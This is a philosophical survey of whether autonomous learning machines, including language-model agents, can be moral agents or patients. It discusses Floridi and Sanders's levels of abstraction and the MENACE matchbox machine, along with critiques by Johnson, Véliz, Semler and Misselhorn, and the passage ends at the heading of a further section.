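# Autonomous learning machines as a new class of entity in moral philosophy

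## Moral agents, moral patients and machines that learn

Autonomous learning machines are computer systems, with or without robot bodies, that change their behaviour through experience and act with little human supervision. They include driverless cars, drones that select targets, software that manages power grids and programs that do office work on a person's behalf. Most ethical theory uses two roles. A moral agent is an entity whose actions can be morally right or wrong, and a moral patient is an entity that others can wrong, or can benefit in a way that matters morally. An adult human is both, a dog is only a patient on most modern views, and a hammer is neither. A machine that has worked out its own way of doing a job and does it unsupervised looks somewhat like an agent but not much like a patient. Philosophers disagree about whether that makes it an unusual tool or a new kind of entity.

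### Agents and patients

Philosophers disagree about how much of a mind a moral agent needs. According to the philosopher of technology Philip Brey (2014), existing definitions tend to stress that moral agents can reason and judge about right and wrong, that others expect them to keep to moral standards, and that they answer for what they do. A machine would need something close to a human mind to meet these definitions. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders (2004) proposed a less demanding definition in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*. They count anything that can do good or evil as a moral agent, with or without free will or mental states. They use "accountability" to mean being the source of a good or bad action, and distinguish it from moral responsibility, which means being a fitting target of praise or blame.

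A moral patient is an entity with moral status, also called moral standing. *The Grounds of Moral Status*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines this as mattering morally for one's own sake. Slashing a painting wrongs its owner and perhaps the public, but not the painting, whereas burning a cat wrongs the cat, if cats have moral status, whoever owns it and whether or not anyone finds out. Utilitarians understand moral status as a claim to have one's pleasures and pains counted in the sum that decides which act is best. Other philosophers hold that we can owe things to an entity even when the sum favours a different act. Some of them recognise degrees of moral status. The highest, full moral status, carries a very strong presumption against killing its holder, even to save several others.

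Floridi and Sanders, in the 2011 reprint of *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, identify five logical relations between the class of moral agents and the class of moral patients, but nearly all ethical theory uses one of two. In Kant's view the classes are identical, so all those who can do wrong, and only those, can be wronged. He tied moral standing to the capacity to act on rational principles, and said that animals "are not self-conscious and are there merely as the means to an end" (quoted in *A Critique of the Kantian Theory of Indirect Duties to Animals*, 2014). He still condemned cruelty to animals, but for the sake of people, since someone who grows used to hurting dogs may go on to hurt humans. Philosophers call such duties indirect.

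Most animal ethics instead treats A as a proper subset of P, so all agents are patients but many patients are not agents. Tom Regan, a leading defender of animal rights, argued that animals have rights for the same reason people do, because each has a life that can go well or badly for it. Other philosophers give animals direct but unequal standing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animals and Ethics* separates their theories from those that grant animals equal standing.

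Infants are a problem for Kant's view because a newborn cannot act rightly or wrongly, yet ordinary opinion gives it the same full moral status as an adult. If ordinary opinion is right, this status cannot depend on the ability to act morally. It is hard to say what it does depend on, since the survey of theories in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy found none that fully justifies giving full moral status to every infant while withholding it from most animals.

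Neither view allows for a pure agent, something that can do wrong but cannot be wronged. Floridi and Sanders thought that such a being would have to be supernatural, like Aristotle's God, which affects the world but cannot be affected by it. A machine that does harm but has no welfare of its own would also be a candidate, at least for anyone who accepts the thin notion of agency. Floridi and Sanders avoid this result by counting artificial agents as patients too, though whether a machine can be harmed is a separate dispute.

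### Control and knowledge

A toddler who pulls a pan off the stove causes the burn that follows, but few people would blame the toddler. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* notes that philosophers generally take very young children, like non-human animals, to lack the powers that moral responsibility requires. Liability differs from both causation and moral responsibility. It is a legal duty to pay for or answer for harm, and it can hold where nobody was at fault.

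Philosophers usually place two conditions on moral responsibility, now called the control condition and the epistemic, or knowledge, condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds both in Aristotle, who held that praise and blame are appropriate only for voluntary acts. For him, an act is voluntary if it originates in the agent, without outside compulsion, and the agent is aware of what he is doing.

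The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates the knowledge condition with an accident in a gym. John presses a button that starts a treadmill while Mary is standing on it, and she falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he seems blameless. It seems he would be at fault only if he was aware of what he was doing, what made it wrong, what might happen as a result, and that he could have done something else. Philosophers dispute each of these requirements. For example, many require only that he could reasonably have foreseen the harm.

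Ignorance does not always excuse. Suppose John had thrown away the gym's instruction booklet unread. Most philosophers would then blame him for his ignorance, and through it for the broken arm. Michael Zimmerman and other sceptics argue that John deserves blame for throwing away the booklet only if he knew at the time that this was wrong and might leave him dangerously ignorant. If he did not know, he is blameworthy only if his ignorance resulted from some earlier wrong that he committed knowingly. Often there is no such wrong, so the sceptics conclude that much ordinary blame is mistaken. Critics answer that this excuses too many people. A babysitter who forgets an infant's allergy and serves the wrong food has no conscious thought of danger and still seems blameworthy. Anyone who releases a machine without knowing what it has learned is in a position similar to John's, and whether they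 are blameworthy depends on which side of this dispute is right.

Control is harder to define. The traditional view is that control requires the ability to do otherwise. Harry Frankfurt offered a counterexample in 1969. Black wants Jones to do something and will interfere with Jones's thinking if Jones wavers. Jones never wavers. He could not have done otherwise, yet he acted on his own and seems responsible. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza concluded in 1998 that control depends on the process that actually produced the act. That process must be the agent's own, and it must respond to reasons, including moral ones, in an intelligible pattern. A hypnotised man fails this test because he would do the same thing whatever reasons there were. A machine that tracks rewards but cannot recognise that an act would be cruel also fails.

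Moritz Schlick had offered a much easier test in 1930. He held that the responsible party is whoever punishment or reward must act on to change future conduct. Dogs pass this test and, if it is taken literally, so does a program that learns from rewards, which is a reason to suspect that the test is too easy. R. Jay Wallace objects that theories of this kind leave out the attitude involved in blame, which is directed at a particular person for a past wrong.

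### Resentment and gratitude

Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) had put that attitude at the centre of the subject. A man who treads on a woman's hand while trying to help her may hurt her as much as one who does it out of contempt, but she will resent the contempt in a way she will not resent the clumsiness. Similarly, people feel grateful for a benefit someone meant them to have, and much less so for a lucky side effect of someone else's plans. Strawson called such feelings reactive attitudes. They respond to the good or ill will others show us, and they involve a demand for some degree of regard.

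Strawson distinguished two kinds of plea against resentment. "He didn't know" and "he was pushed" are what Gary Watson later called excuses. We still demand regard from the man, but accept that he did not withhold it this time. "He's only a child" is an exemption, and when we accept it we drop the demand. We then take an objective attitude towards the exempt person, seeing a being "to be managed or handled or cured or trained".

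Engineers already treat machines this way. When a robot arm injures a worker, "it didn't know she was there" may be true, but it is an odd excuse, since nobody expected goodwill from the arm. On Strawson's account, the machine is exempt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a standing worry about this account. If being responsible consists in being the target of a community's reactive attitudes, then whatever the community resents is responsible, and its practices are beyond criticism. A society that came to sincerely resent its machines would thereby make them responsible. Wallace keeps the link between responsibility and practice but asks whether the practice is fair to those it holds responsible, which at least gives critics a standard to appeal to.

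### How a machine learns

An ordinary program follows rules that a programmer wrote. Typical industrial robots follow a fixed script with little sensing and no learning, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*. A learning system instead starts as a general formula with adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets.

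The simplest case has a single weight, *w*, and multiplies its input *x* by it. Suppose an example calls for an output *y* of 6 when the input is 2, and *w* starts at 1. The system outputs 2. Training needs a measure of error, called the loss, and a common choice is the squared difference, L = (*wx* − *y*)², which here comes to 16. The procedure then moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

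new *w* = old *w* − η × (dL/d*w*)

Here η is a small step size and dL/d*w* is the slope of the loss, 2*x*(*wx* − *y*), which equals −16. With η at 0.05, the weight rises from 1 to 1.8 and the output from 2 to 3.6. A second step brings the output to 4.56, and further steps bring it closer to 6. The system ends up multiplying by three, although no one programmed that rule.

A neural network does this with millions or billions of weights at once, in layers that feed into one another. Rewards can take the place of examples. The system tries actions and receives a score for each, and the procedure shifts the weights so that high-scoring actions become more likely. People choose the examples, the rewards and the shape of the network, so they bear much responsibility. But they do not write the rules that result, and they usually cannot work them out from the weights. Müller (2020) writes in *Ethics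 of Artificial Intelligence* that the programmer does not really know which patterns in the data the system has used.

Müller adds that these patterns change as new data or feedback comes in. That is true of systems that keep learning while in use, such as a spam filter that adjusts whenever a user moves a message to the junk folder. Many other systems finish training before release, and their weights stay fixed until the maker issues a new version. The difference matters for blame because a maker can test a finished set of weights before anyone relies on it, while a system that keeps learning may come to behave in ways that nobody tested.

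Today's language-model agents fit neither description neatly. A language model is a network that has learned to continue text. An agent is such a model with access to tools, such as a browser or a company's files, running in a loop in which it takes a step, receives the result and takes another. The model's weights usually stay fixed in use, but the agent's behaviour still changes, because each step depends on the context (the instructions, documents and earlier results in front of the model) and because many agents store notes and load them again in later sessions. For example, an agent with a note from last week that a customer prefers refunds to vouchers will act differently this week with the same weights, and deleting the note restores the old behaviour. Whether the agent has adaptability, the capacity to change the rules by which it acts through experience, therefore depends on whether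 the notes count as part of it. Floridi and Sanders make adaptability a criterion of agency, alongside interactivity and autonomy, so the answer can determine whether the system meets their definition.

### Autonomy and oversight

Kant used "autonomy" to mean a rational being's capacity to bind itself to a moral law that its own reason supplies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) explains that in computer science the word usually means that a system can perform complex tasks in unpredictable surroundings for long periods without a human directing it. The term "operational autonomy" distinguishes this engineering sense from Kant's. A Mars rover that picks its own route has a fair amount of operational autonomy but no autonomy in Kant's sense. A conscript under close orders has almost no operational autonomy, but he can judge an order wrong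 and refuse it, which is the capacity Kant cared about.

Engineers and lawyers commonly grade operational autonomy by what a human still does. With a human "in the loop", a person must approve each act, as in decision support, where the system recommends and the person decides. With a human "on the loop", the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With the human "out of the loop", no one approves or supervises the individual act, although people still built the machine and switched it on.

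The formal grade of human control can overstate the control a person really has. Judges in several US states use risk scores from a computer program in sentencing and parole decisions. A 2016 investigation of the scores of 7,000 defendants showed that the judges did not fully understand how the program arrived at them, partly because its method was proprietary. Each judge was in the loop but met the knowledge condition only in part. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine of the 1980s, had human operators at its controls and still gave massive overdoses to six patients, three of whom eventually died. One operator ignored the machine's cryptic error messages and missed an overdose. She testified that she had grown used to the messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety.

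Landmines have long worked without human supervision, and nobody mistakes them for moral agents, so the lack of supervision cannot be what makes learning machines a new problem. The table compares learning machines with landmines and some more familiar cases. In it, "harm" means making things worse for the entity itself, not just breaking it, and a "sanction" is a penalty that the entity has some reason to mind.

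| | Does it start actions? | Does it learn? | Can others harm it? | Can it understand reasons? | Can others sanction it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult human | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Infant | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not yet | No |
| Dog | Yes | Yes | Yes | **Disputed** | Yes, as training |
| Company | Yes, through its staff | Yes, through staff and records | **Disputed** | **Disputed** | Yes, by fines |
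| Landmine | No, it only reacts | No | No | No | No |
| Learning machine | Yes, within its task | Yes, often only before release | **Disputed** | **Disputed** | **Disputed** |

People disagree about whether the dog ever acts for a reason or only follows cues and habits. They also disagree about whether the company is anything that can be harmed, or that can reason, beyond the people who work there and own the shares. For the machine, the answers depend on one another. An engineer can retrain it or switch it off, but that is a sanction only if the machine has something to lose, and it can heed a moral reason only if its learning is more than the pursuit of a score. For a normal adult, the answer to all five questions is yes, so everyday morality has never had to decide which of them makes someone a moral agent. If a machine starts actions and learns, but the answer to the other three questions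 is no, can what it does still be morally wrong?

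## The argument that a machine can be a moral agent without a mind

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders argue that a machine can do wrong without having a mind or deserving blame, a view they call "mind-less morality". Their argument begins by fixing which features of a system an observer may take into account. Most critics attack this choice of features because it leaves out the ones they care about most, such as intentions and feelings. Philosophers still debate the idea, and in *A Study and Evaluation of the Mindless Morality Theory*, Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri (2026) assess it as a basis for attributing moral agency to artificial agents.

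### Levels of abstraction

People disagree about what an agent is partly because they describe things in different ways without saying so. Floridi and Sanders propose making each description explicit by stating its level of abstraction, which is a finite, non-empty set of observables. An observable is a variable, with a stated type of value, that represents a feature of a system, such as a car's speed in miles per hour. In their example, three people discuss a vehicle. Anne, who might buy it, mentions the anti-theft device and the single previous owner. Ben, who tinkers with machines, mentions the replacement engine, and Carole, an economist, mentions the price of spare parts. They do not contradict one another, because each uses different observables. A level that combined Anne's and Ben's observables would be lower, or more concrete, than either of theirs.

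Some descriptions are still better than others. Some levels explain more or fit the data better, and two people who use the same level can compare their results.

Floridi and Sanders treat anything that changes as a system that moves between states. A transition is external if it involves input from the environment or output to it, and otherwise internal. The same transition can be either, depending on the level of abstraction, which is the set of features an observer records. To someone who records only a car's speed, acceleration to 60 miles an hour looks internal. If the observer also records the position of the accelerator pedal, the transition is external because it responds to input.

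An agent, at a given level, must be interactive, autonomous and adaptable. Interactive means that it and its environment can act on each other. Autonomous here means only that it can change state without directly responding to input. Adaptable means that its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state. An ordinary thermostat is interactive but neither autonomous nor adaptable, so it is not an agent.

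They choose this level by starting with one that is too abstract and adding detail. If an agent is anything that affects its surroundings, a person called Jan is no different from an earthquake. They think an earthquake can hardly count as an agent, so they conclude that the starting level leaves out too much and add observables. Their method therefore relies on a prior opinion about which things are agents, and critics can use the same reasoning against them.

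### A matchbox machine that learns

Floridi and Sanders's main example is MENACE, the Matchbox Educable Noughts and Crosses Engine, which Donald Michie built from matchboxes and beads and described in 1961. It learns to play noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). There are about 300 boxes, one for each position in which it may have to move, and each box holds coloured beads that stand for the legal moves. The operator finds the box for the current position, draws a bead at random and makes that move. After the game, the operator adjusts the beads in each box that was used, at most five in all. In Floridi and Sanders's version, a loss removes the bead for the move, a draw doubles it and a win quadruples it.

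An empty board offers only three different opening moves (a corner, a side or the centre), since the others are rotations of these. Suppose the first box starts with one bead for each. The probability of a move is the number of beads for it, *n*, divided by the number of beads in the box, *N*:

*p* = *n*/*N*

Each opening has a probability of 1/3. Suppose the operator draws the bead for the corner. If MENACE wins, the box then holds four corner beads and two others, and the probability of a corner opening rises to 4/6. A draw would instead raise it to 2/4, and a loss would reduce it to 0. If MENACE wins and then loses with the same opening, the operator removes one corner bead after the loss, and the probability falls from 4/6 to 3/5. After enough games, no bead the operator can draw will produce a losing move.

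Whether MENACE is an agent depends on what the observer records. Someone who watches a single game sees it reply to the opponent's moves, so it is interactive. It also seems autonomous, because nothing the observer can see determines which reply it will make. But the observer cannot tell from one game whether its way of choosing moves ever changes. Someone who watches a long series of games sees it favour some openings more and more and stop losing. Its rule for choosing moves appears to have changed, so it is adaptable and qualifies as an agent.

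A third observer can open the boxes and read the operator's instructions. For this observer, the number of beads is part of the machine's visible state, and the rule consists of *p* = *n*/*N* and the instructions for adding and removing beads. Playing games changes the state but not the rule, so at this level MENACE is not adaptable and therefore not an agent.

The same three levels apply to a language-model agent, such as one that handles complaints for a shop and keeps notes between sessions. Like MENACE, it is interactive and autonomous at all three, so whether it meets the criteria for agency at each level depends on whether it is adaptable there.

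| Level | MENACE | Language-model agent | Adaptable? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One episode | One game | One complaint | No | No |
| A series | Many games | Months of complaints | Yes | Yes |
| The full system | Boxes, beads and instructions | Code, weights, notes and context | No | No |

Over several months, a shop manager might see the agent adjust to a customer's preferences, while an engineer with access to the full system would see only a new line in the notes. Even if the weights changed during use, the engineer would still not consider the agent adaptable, because the engineer could treat the weights as part of the state and the training procedure as the fixed rule. A program that rewrote its own training procedure would do so according to some further rule, so no learning program is adaptable in this sense at the level of the full system. This holds even if the engineer does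 not understand the weights, as long as they are among the observables.

### Causing good and evil

An agent is a moral agent if it is capable of a morally significant action, meaning one that can cause moral good or evil. Three years earlier, in *Artificial evil and the foundation of computer ethics*, Floridi and Sanders (2001) had defined an evil action as one that can damage a patient's welfare severely and unnecessarily. On that definition, an action is evil because of its effect on the patient, whatever the state of mind behind it. They preferred "damage" to "harm" because "harm" suggests a victim with a nervous system, and they wanted to include damage to programs and data. Someone who thinks that only sentient beings can be wronged can still accept the rule about moral agents and apply it to a smaller class of patients.

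*On the Morality of Artificial Agents* tests the rule on a case in a hospital. An observer watches two entities, H and W, through a security camera. Both record facts about a patient's health, adjust the room's temperature, and revise their procedures based on which treatments have worked. H kills the patient and W cures her. Both acted on the information they had, could have acted differently, and were not simply following fixed instructions. One is human and the other is a machine, but the observer cannot tell which is which. Floridi and Sanders conclude that anyone who counts the human as a moral agent should count the machine as one too.

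The observer cannot tell H from W because the camera does not record the features on which they might differ, so the case is less decisive than it looks. Floridi and Sanders rejected a higher level of abstraction at which an observer could not tell Jan from an earthquake. They concluded that the level was wrong, not that earthquakes are agents. A critic can likewise argue that the camera provides the wrong level for comparing H and W. But the case does show that the critic must name the missing feature and explain why morality depends on it.

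To judge whether an agent is good or bad, Floridi and Sanders use a threshold function. This takes the values of all the observables and returns a single number. The agent is good if the number never exceeds an agreed tolerance. They illustrate it with an imaginary hospital thermostat that responds to patients' well-being and can revise its own criteria. Suppose the staff score comfort and sleep from 0 to 10. They want a patient to be at (8, 8), and the patient is in fact at (7, 6). The function is the distance between the two points:

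√((8 − 7)² + (8 − 6)²) = √5 ≈ 2.24

With a tolerance of 2, the thermostat fails. If the patient's sleep improved to 7, the distance would fall to about 1.41 and the thermostat would pass. For an email filter, the function could be the percentage of messages it misfiles.

Floridi and Sanders acknowledge that people have to set the tolerance by ethical judgement. Choosing the function takes judgement too. A patient at (9, 10) is also √5 from (8, 8), so the thermostat would fail just as badly for making someone more comfortable and better rested than the staff had planned. The thermostat cannot notice that this is absurd and choose another function, so a person has to. The method gives a clear standard for checking a machine's performance, but all the moral thinking in the example comes from the staff.

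### Accountability without responsibility

Floridi and Sanders consider several features that a critic might say are missing. Goals are the easiest to deal with. Programs can pursue and revise goals, so an observer could add goals to the list of observables and still be unable to tell H from W.

Intentions pose a harder problem for the argument, since a machine may not mean anything by what it does. Its defenders reply that no observer has guaranteed access to anyone's intentions, human or artificial. In their view, whether an agent meant to cause harm matters only for the later question of whether it is morally responsible. They add that a consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, would still see people as sources of good and harm even if a description of them left out every thought and feeling.

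On freedom, Floridi and Sanders reply that artificial agents are already free in the sense of being non-deterministic, and that they could have acted differently had they chosen differently. This reply is weak. MENACE, a matchbox machine that learns noughts and crosses, looks non-deterministic partly because the observer cannot see its beads, and a roulette wheel is unpredictable too. The control condition for moral responsibility requires that the process that produced the act respond to reasons, which an unpredictable process may not do.

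Floridi and Sanders take the objection about responsibility most seriously, and they concede that it would be ridiculous to blame a program. But they deny that a moral agent must be a fitting target of blame. Parents tell small children that they have done something bad long before the children are responsible for what they do. A search-and-rescue dog that finds a missing person is the source of a morally good action, even though the dog is playing a game. Oedipus did his best not to kill his father but killed him anyway, and was the source of the evil without being to blame for it. Floridi and Sanders would call the dog and Oedipus accountable but not responsible, and they put learning machines in the same position.

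The dog is a good example of a source of benefit that deserves no moral credit. The example does not settle whether the dog is a *moral* agent, since it could equally be an agent whose action happened to have a morally good result. Oedipus is a less helpful comparison. His story is tragic because he comes to understand what he has done and cannot bear it, and a machine without a mind cannot understand or suffer in that way.

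Floridi and Sanders also think that their view has practical advantages. Teams build large programs with bought-in components and automated tools, and other people maintain them for years, so it may be impossible to trace a fault to one person. In the same year, Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines can leave nobody responsible for a harm. Floridi and Sanders propose that people deal with the machine directly, using three measures that correspond to human penalties. Monitoring and repair correspond to mild social censure, removal to a disconnected part of the network corresponds to isolation, and deletion without a backup corresponds to execution. Antivirus software already offers similar options for infected files. Floridi and Sanders also find that nearly all the rules of conduct in the Association for Computing Machinery's 1992 code of professional ethics make sense for programs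 as well as programmers.

These measures are sensible, but they do not depend on the claim that machines are moral agents. Floridi and Sanders themselves say that re-engineering a program is no more a punishment than building higher banks along a river that floods. People build the banks without treating the river as a moral agent, and engineers can take a dangerous program off the network without treating it as one. The idea of accountability adds a way to say that the machine was the source of the harm while leaving open who, if anyone, is to blame.

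### When someone reads the code

MENACE stops being an agent when an observer looks inside the boxes. Many readers find this hard to accept, because opening a matchbox does nothing to the machine. Oddly, it would also mean that if a company published the full code and weights of a harmful program, the program would no longer be accountable from the point of view of anyone able to inspect it. A company that wanted its product to count as the source of a harm would then have a reason to keep the code secret.

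Floridi and Sanders reply that some levels of abstraction suit a purpose better than others. Users of commercial software usually cannot see the code, so a level that leaves it out is appropriate for them. That explains why users may talk about the program as an agent, but not why their view should settle a moral question when the maker has a fuller view. Richard Lucas argues in *Levels of Abstraction and Morality* (2012) that no level is the natural one, and that the level used for H and W is too artificial and simple to capture morality.

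Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, compare the user's view of an artificial agent with the designer's. They describe the agent as a system controlled by a table, which it may or may not be able to modify. If it cannot modify the table, the designer can see a difference between the agent and a human being. They argue that such an agent is not a moral agent and that its designer is fully responsible for what it does. They also argue that even if an agent can rewrite the whole table and meets Floridi and Sanders's conditions for moral agency, its designer retains strong moral responsibility.

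Floridi and Sanders could accept this last point, since a machine can be the source of a harm while its designer is to blame. The first point is more damaging, because it treats the designer's view as the one that counts. A language-model agent with fixed weights and editable notes falls between the two cases, and its designer can see exactly which parts are fixed and which can change.

An observer could repair the criterion of adaptability simply by asking whether experience changes how a system responds to the same situation. After one win, MENACE is twice as likely to open in the corner, whether or not anyone has counted the beads or knows how the change came about. Floridi and Sanders come close to this view when they remark that adaptability may follow from interactivity and autonomy if a system stores its rules in its visible state. That remark is hard to reconcile with their verdict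 on the open matchboxes.

The repair would also protect human agency. Floridi and Sanders leave open whether science could one day describe a person completely as a system of states and rules. If it could, their verdict on the open matchboxes would apply to people too, and people would stop being agents at that level of abstraction. Under the repaired criterion, both people and MENACE remain adaptable however much an observer knows. But the level of abstraction would then matter much less in the theory, and the case for mindless moral agency would depend mainly on the rule about causing good and evil.

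### Intentions and freedom

The computer ethicist Deborah Johnson, in *Computer systems* (2006), starts from a traditional account of action. Behaviour counts as action, and so as something people can judge morally, only if it meets five conditions:

1. The agent has internal mental states, such as beliefs and desires, and one of them is an intending to act.
2. The agent does something outwardly, such as moving its body.
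3. The internal state causes the outward event.
4. The outward event has an effect.
5. The effect falls on a patient, someone it can help or harm.

Johnson accepts that computers can meet the last four conditions. A computer signal that switches off a life-support machine is an outward event with an internal cause, and it harms a patient. But she thinks computers fail the first condition because they have no mental states and, above all, no intending to act. John and Jack may have the same beliefs and desires about Mary, and each may have a gun within reach, but only John shoots. The difference, according to Johnson, is that John freely formed an intending to act.

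Johnson does not conclude that machines are morally neutral. She calls computers moral entities, which are parts of human moral action but never moral agents on their own. A landmine may kill a child years after a war, though neither its designer nor the soldier who laid it intended that. Their intentions still explain why it was there and why it exploded. Johnson then imagines a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, plants a worm (harmful software) in them, and learns better methods as it goes. After a while, neither its designer nor its user knows exactly how it works. Johnson thinks this changes nothing, because "Even when it learns, it learns as it was programmed to learn." The designer and the user have taken a risk, and they act together with the program.

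This is also her answer to the case of H and W. She thinks a level of abstraction is irrelevant to moral agency if it separates the machine from the people who made it and use it. The camera in the hospital does this, because nobody watching the screen can see who bought W, who installed it or what they wanted it to do.

Johnson is more convincing about the people than about the machine. She grants that some computers may be non-deterministic, that human freedom is somewhat mysterious, and that we cannot know whether computers' freedom is or will be like ours. From this she concludes that computers can never be independent moral agents. But if we cannot know whether their freedom is like ours, we have reason to doubt that machines are free, not to conclude that they never could be.

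### Whether moral agency needs consciousness

A more common objection is that a moral agent must be conscious. Kenneth Himma, in *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, says that moral agents must be able to choose freely and must know right from wrong. If someone injects a man with a drug that makes him uncontrollably angry, the man has not freely chosen what he does next. Knowing right from wrong involves understanding moral concepts, grasping basic principles, spotting the facts that make a principle relevant, and applying it correctly to plain cases.

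None of this mentions consciousness, but Himma thinks it is reasonable to believe that both capacities depend on it. He says praise and punishment make sense only for beings that can feel emotions such as pride and shame. Floridi and Sanders could agree, since they do not want to praise or punish machines. Himma uses "accountable" to mean morally responsible, whereas they use the word in its thinner sense. He gives a good reason not to blame machines but little reason to reject the thinner notion of accountability.

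In *Moral zombies*, Carissa Véliz (2021) argues against the thinner notion of moral agency. She argues that to be a moral agent just is to be responsible for one's moral actions, so nobody can identify a moral agent without also treating it as open to praise and blame. She points out that a hurricane can do great harm without being an agent. She also thinks that Floridi and Sanders use the wrong sense of autonomy, since a tornado can act without human help too. Her objection about autonomy is fair, but a tornado does not learn from experience, so it would fail their test of adaptability.

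Véliz's main argument is a thought experiment about zombies, which in the philosophy of mind are exact physical copies of people that have no experiences. A zombie cries at sad films without feeling sad. A moral zombie behaves exactly as human moral agents do, donating to charity or betraying friends, without ever feeling empathy or guilt. Véliz argues that it could not be a moral agent. Suppose a woman asks a moral zombie to stop stepping on her foot because it hurts, and the zombie moves its foot. Véliz doubts that it moved for the reason the woman gave, because it has never felt pain.

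Véliz argues that a moral agent must act for moral reasons, which requires grasping why they matter. To grasp why someone's pain matters, she thinks, an agent must have some experience of pleasure or pain, though not of every kind, since people who have never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour. In her words, "entities that do not feel cannot value". On her view, a value is only an item on a list with a number attached for a machine without feelings. She thinks present algorithms have no feelings, but admits that she cannot prove it.

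Véliz supports this with examples of what algorithms cannot do. If a for-profit college uses an algorithm to find poor people who might buy a nearly worthless degree, the algorithm cannot wonder whether this is right and resign. If a programmer tells a robot never to make people cry, it won't vaccinate children, and the programmer will have to keep adding exceptions. She also says that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons, since it can only be reprogrammed.

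That last claim does not fit language models well. Their answers change when a user types in an argument, although the program and the weights stay the same. Véliz could answer that the argument is just more input and that the model does not feel its force. If so, her examples of inflexible machines no longer help, and the case against language models rests entirely on the absence of feeling. The moral zombie isolates the question of feeling because it is by definition as flexible as a person.

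In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Jen Semler (2025) argues that a moral agent does not need to feel anything. Semler sets a much higher standard than Floridi and Sanders, whose criteria Semler considers highly revisionary. On Semler's account, a moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons and be morally responsible. This requires the capacity for intentional action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding, and Semler argues that an entity could have all four without any experiences.

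Intentional action requires beliefs, desires and intentions. Someone can believe that Switzerland is a country, and pack a passport accordingly, without the belief feeling like anything. As for moral concepts, an entity that has never felt pain could still know that people in pain want it to stop, that pain affects how they act and that causing it is bad. Semler thinks this is enough for it to know what it ought to do. To be responsive to reasons, it must also give the pain weight in its decisions. If it can choose between a quick route home that injures a bystander and a slower one that injures nobody, it must count the injury as a reason to take the slower one, and choose differently if the facts are different.

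Semler describes moral understanding using a list of abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation of it, give one in their own words, and work out the answer in similar cases. None of these abilities seems to require feeling. People who have no idea what an octopus's pain is like can still understand that it is wrong to make one suffer.

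But the people who judge that octopuses matter have all felt pain themselves, and Véliz claims only that a moral agent needs some such experience. Semler acknowledges this difficulty and admits that the claim about understanding without any consciousness is partly speculative. Semler replies that defenders of consciousness must explain what a little experience adds, since ordinary sadness, for instance, does not enable a person to understand severe depression. Defenders could answer that even a little experience teaches what it is for something to be bad for someone, which a description cannot do, but neither side has a way to test this.

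Psychopaths do not settle the dispute either. Véliz cites them as evidence that intelligence is not enough for moral agency, because they can be intelligent and still lack remorse. Semler replies that they may be moral agents who behave badly, or that their problem may be poor rational self-control. Psychopaths also feel pleasure and pain, so if they are not moral agents, then sentience is not enough either, and moral agency requires something more specific, such as guilt or sympathy.

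Semler does not claim that any existing machine qualifies, and rules out simple chatbots. The four capacities still suggest what to look for in a language-model agent. The shop's agent should change its decision when a morally relevant fact changes, such as when the customer turns out to have been charged twice, but not when the customer merely rewords the complaint. It should also be able to distinguish moral rules from shop conventions. A fluent explanation of why lying is wrong is weak evidence of understanding, because the model has learned from a great deal of human writing on the subject. Correct answers in unfamiliar cases would be better evidence. By contrast, the agent already passes Floridi and Sanders's test if it keeps notes and can cost a customer money.

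If Semler is right and only conscious beings can be wronged, there could be moral agents that are not moral patients. These would be the pure agents that traditional ethics does not allow for.

### Between tools and persons

The philosopher James Moor offered a more gradual scheme, with four kinds of ethical agent. An ethical impact agent is anything whose operation has ethical consequences, such as a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has safeguards built into its design. Examples are a cash machine that pays out the right amount and an aircraft system that warns the pilot when the ground is too close. An explicit ethical agent can identify morally relevant information and work out what to do, much as a chess program works out a move. A full ethical agent can do this too, and has consciousness, intentionality (mental states that are about things)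 and free will.

Floridi and Sanders's category of moral agents does not correspond to any one of Moor's kinds. They count an email filter that learns from its user as a moral agent if it can lose an important message. Moor would class it as only an impact agent, because it has no moral information to work with. Véliz objects to Moor's distinction between his last two kinds, because she thinks that nothing can be an explicit ethical agent without being sentient.

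In *Artificial Systems In-Between Humans and Artifacts* (2022), Catrin Misselhorn defends the explicit kind as a real middle category. She holds that agency comes in degrees of intelligence and of independence from outside control. A chess program is a modest agent. It pursues a goal intelligently, and it plays far better than its programmers, so they cannot be choosing its moves. A machine that processed moral information similarly would be a moral agent in a functional sense. Kant contrasted a person who acts from duty with a shopkeeper who is honest because it is good for business. Misselhorn places the machine between them. Unlike the shopkeeper, it responds to the morally relevant facts as such, but it has no will and no inclinations to overcome.

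This requires more than causing good or evil, but less than having a mind. Misselhorn agrees with Floridi and Sanders that such machines are not morally responsible, and she considers agency without responsibility the central feature of AI systems. She also thinks their status as moral agents depends on humans. Her example is a chatbot that recognises when someone is in a mental crisis and offers help. The last human alive would still be a moral agent, but a chatbot that kept running after humanity died out would not, because nobody would be left to interpret the pixels on its screen.

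The chatbot raises the same problem as the open matchboxes, since in both cases a machine stops being an agent because of a change in its observers. Misselhorn accepts this as a real difference between machines and people. Those who do not accept it can still describe the machine's part in events without calling it an agent. Brey uses the term "moral factor" for anything that has moral implications within a network of people and things, which includes both chatbots and landmines. He allows that some advanced future systems, such as robots, may be able to deliberate about moral questions and so may resemble human moral agents, but he thinks even these will probably lack important features of human agency.

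## The argument that learning machines leave no one responsible

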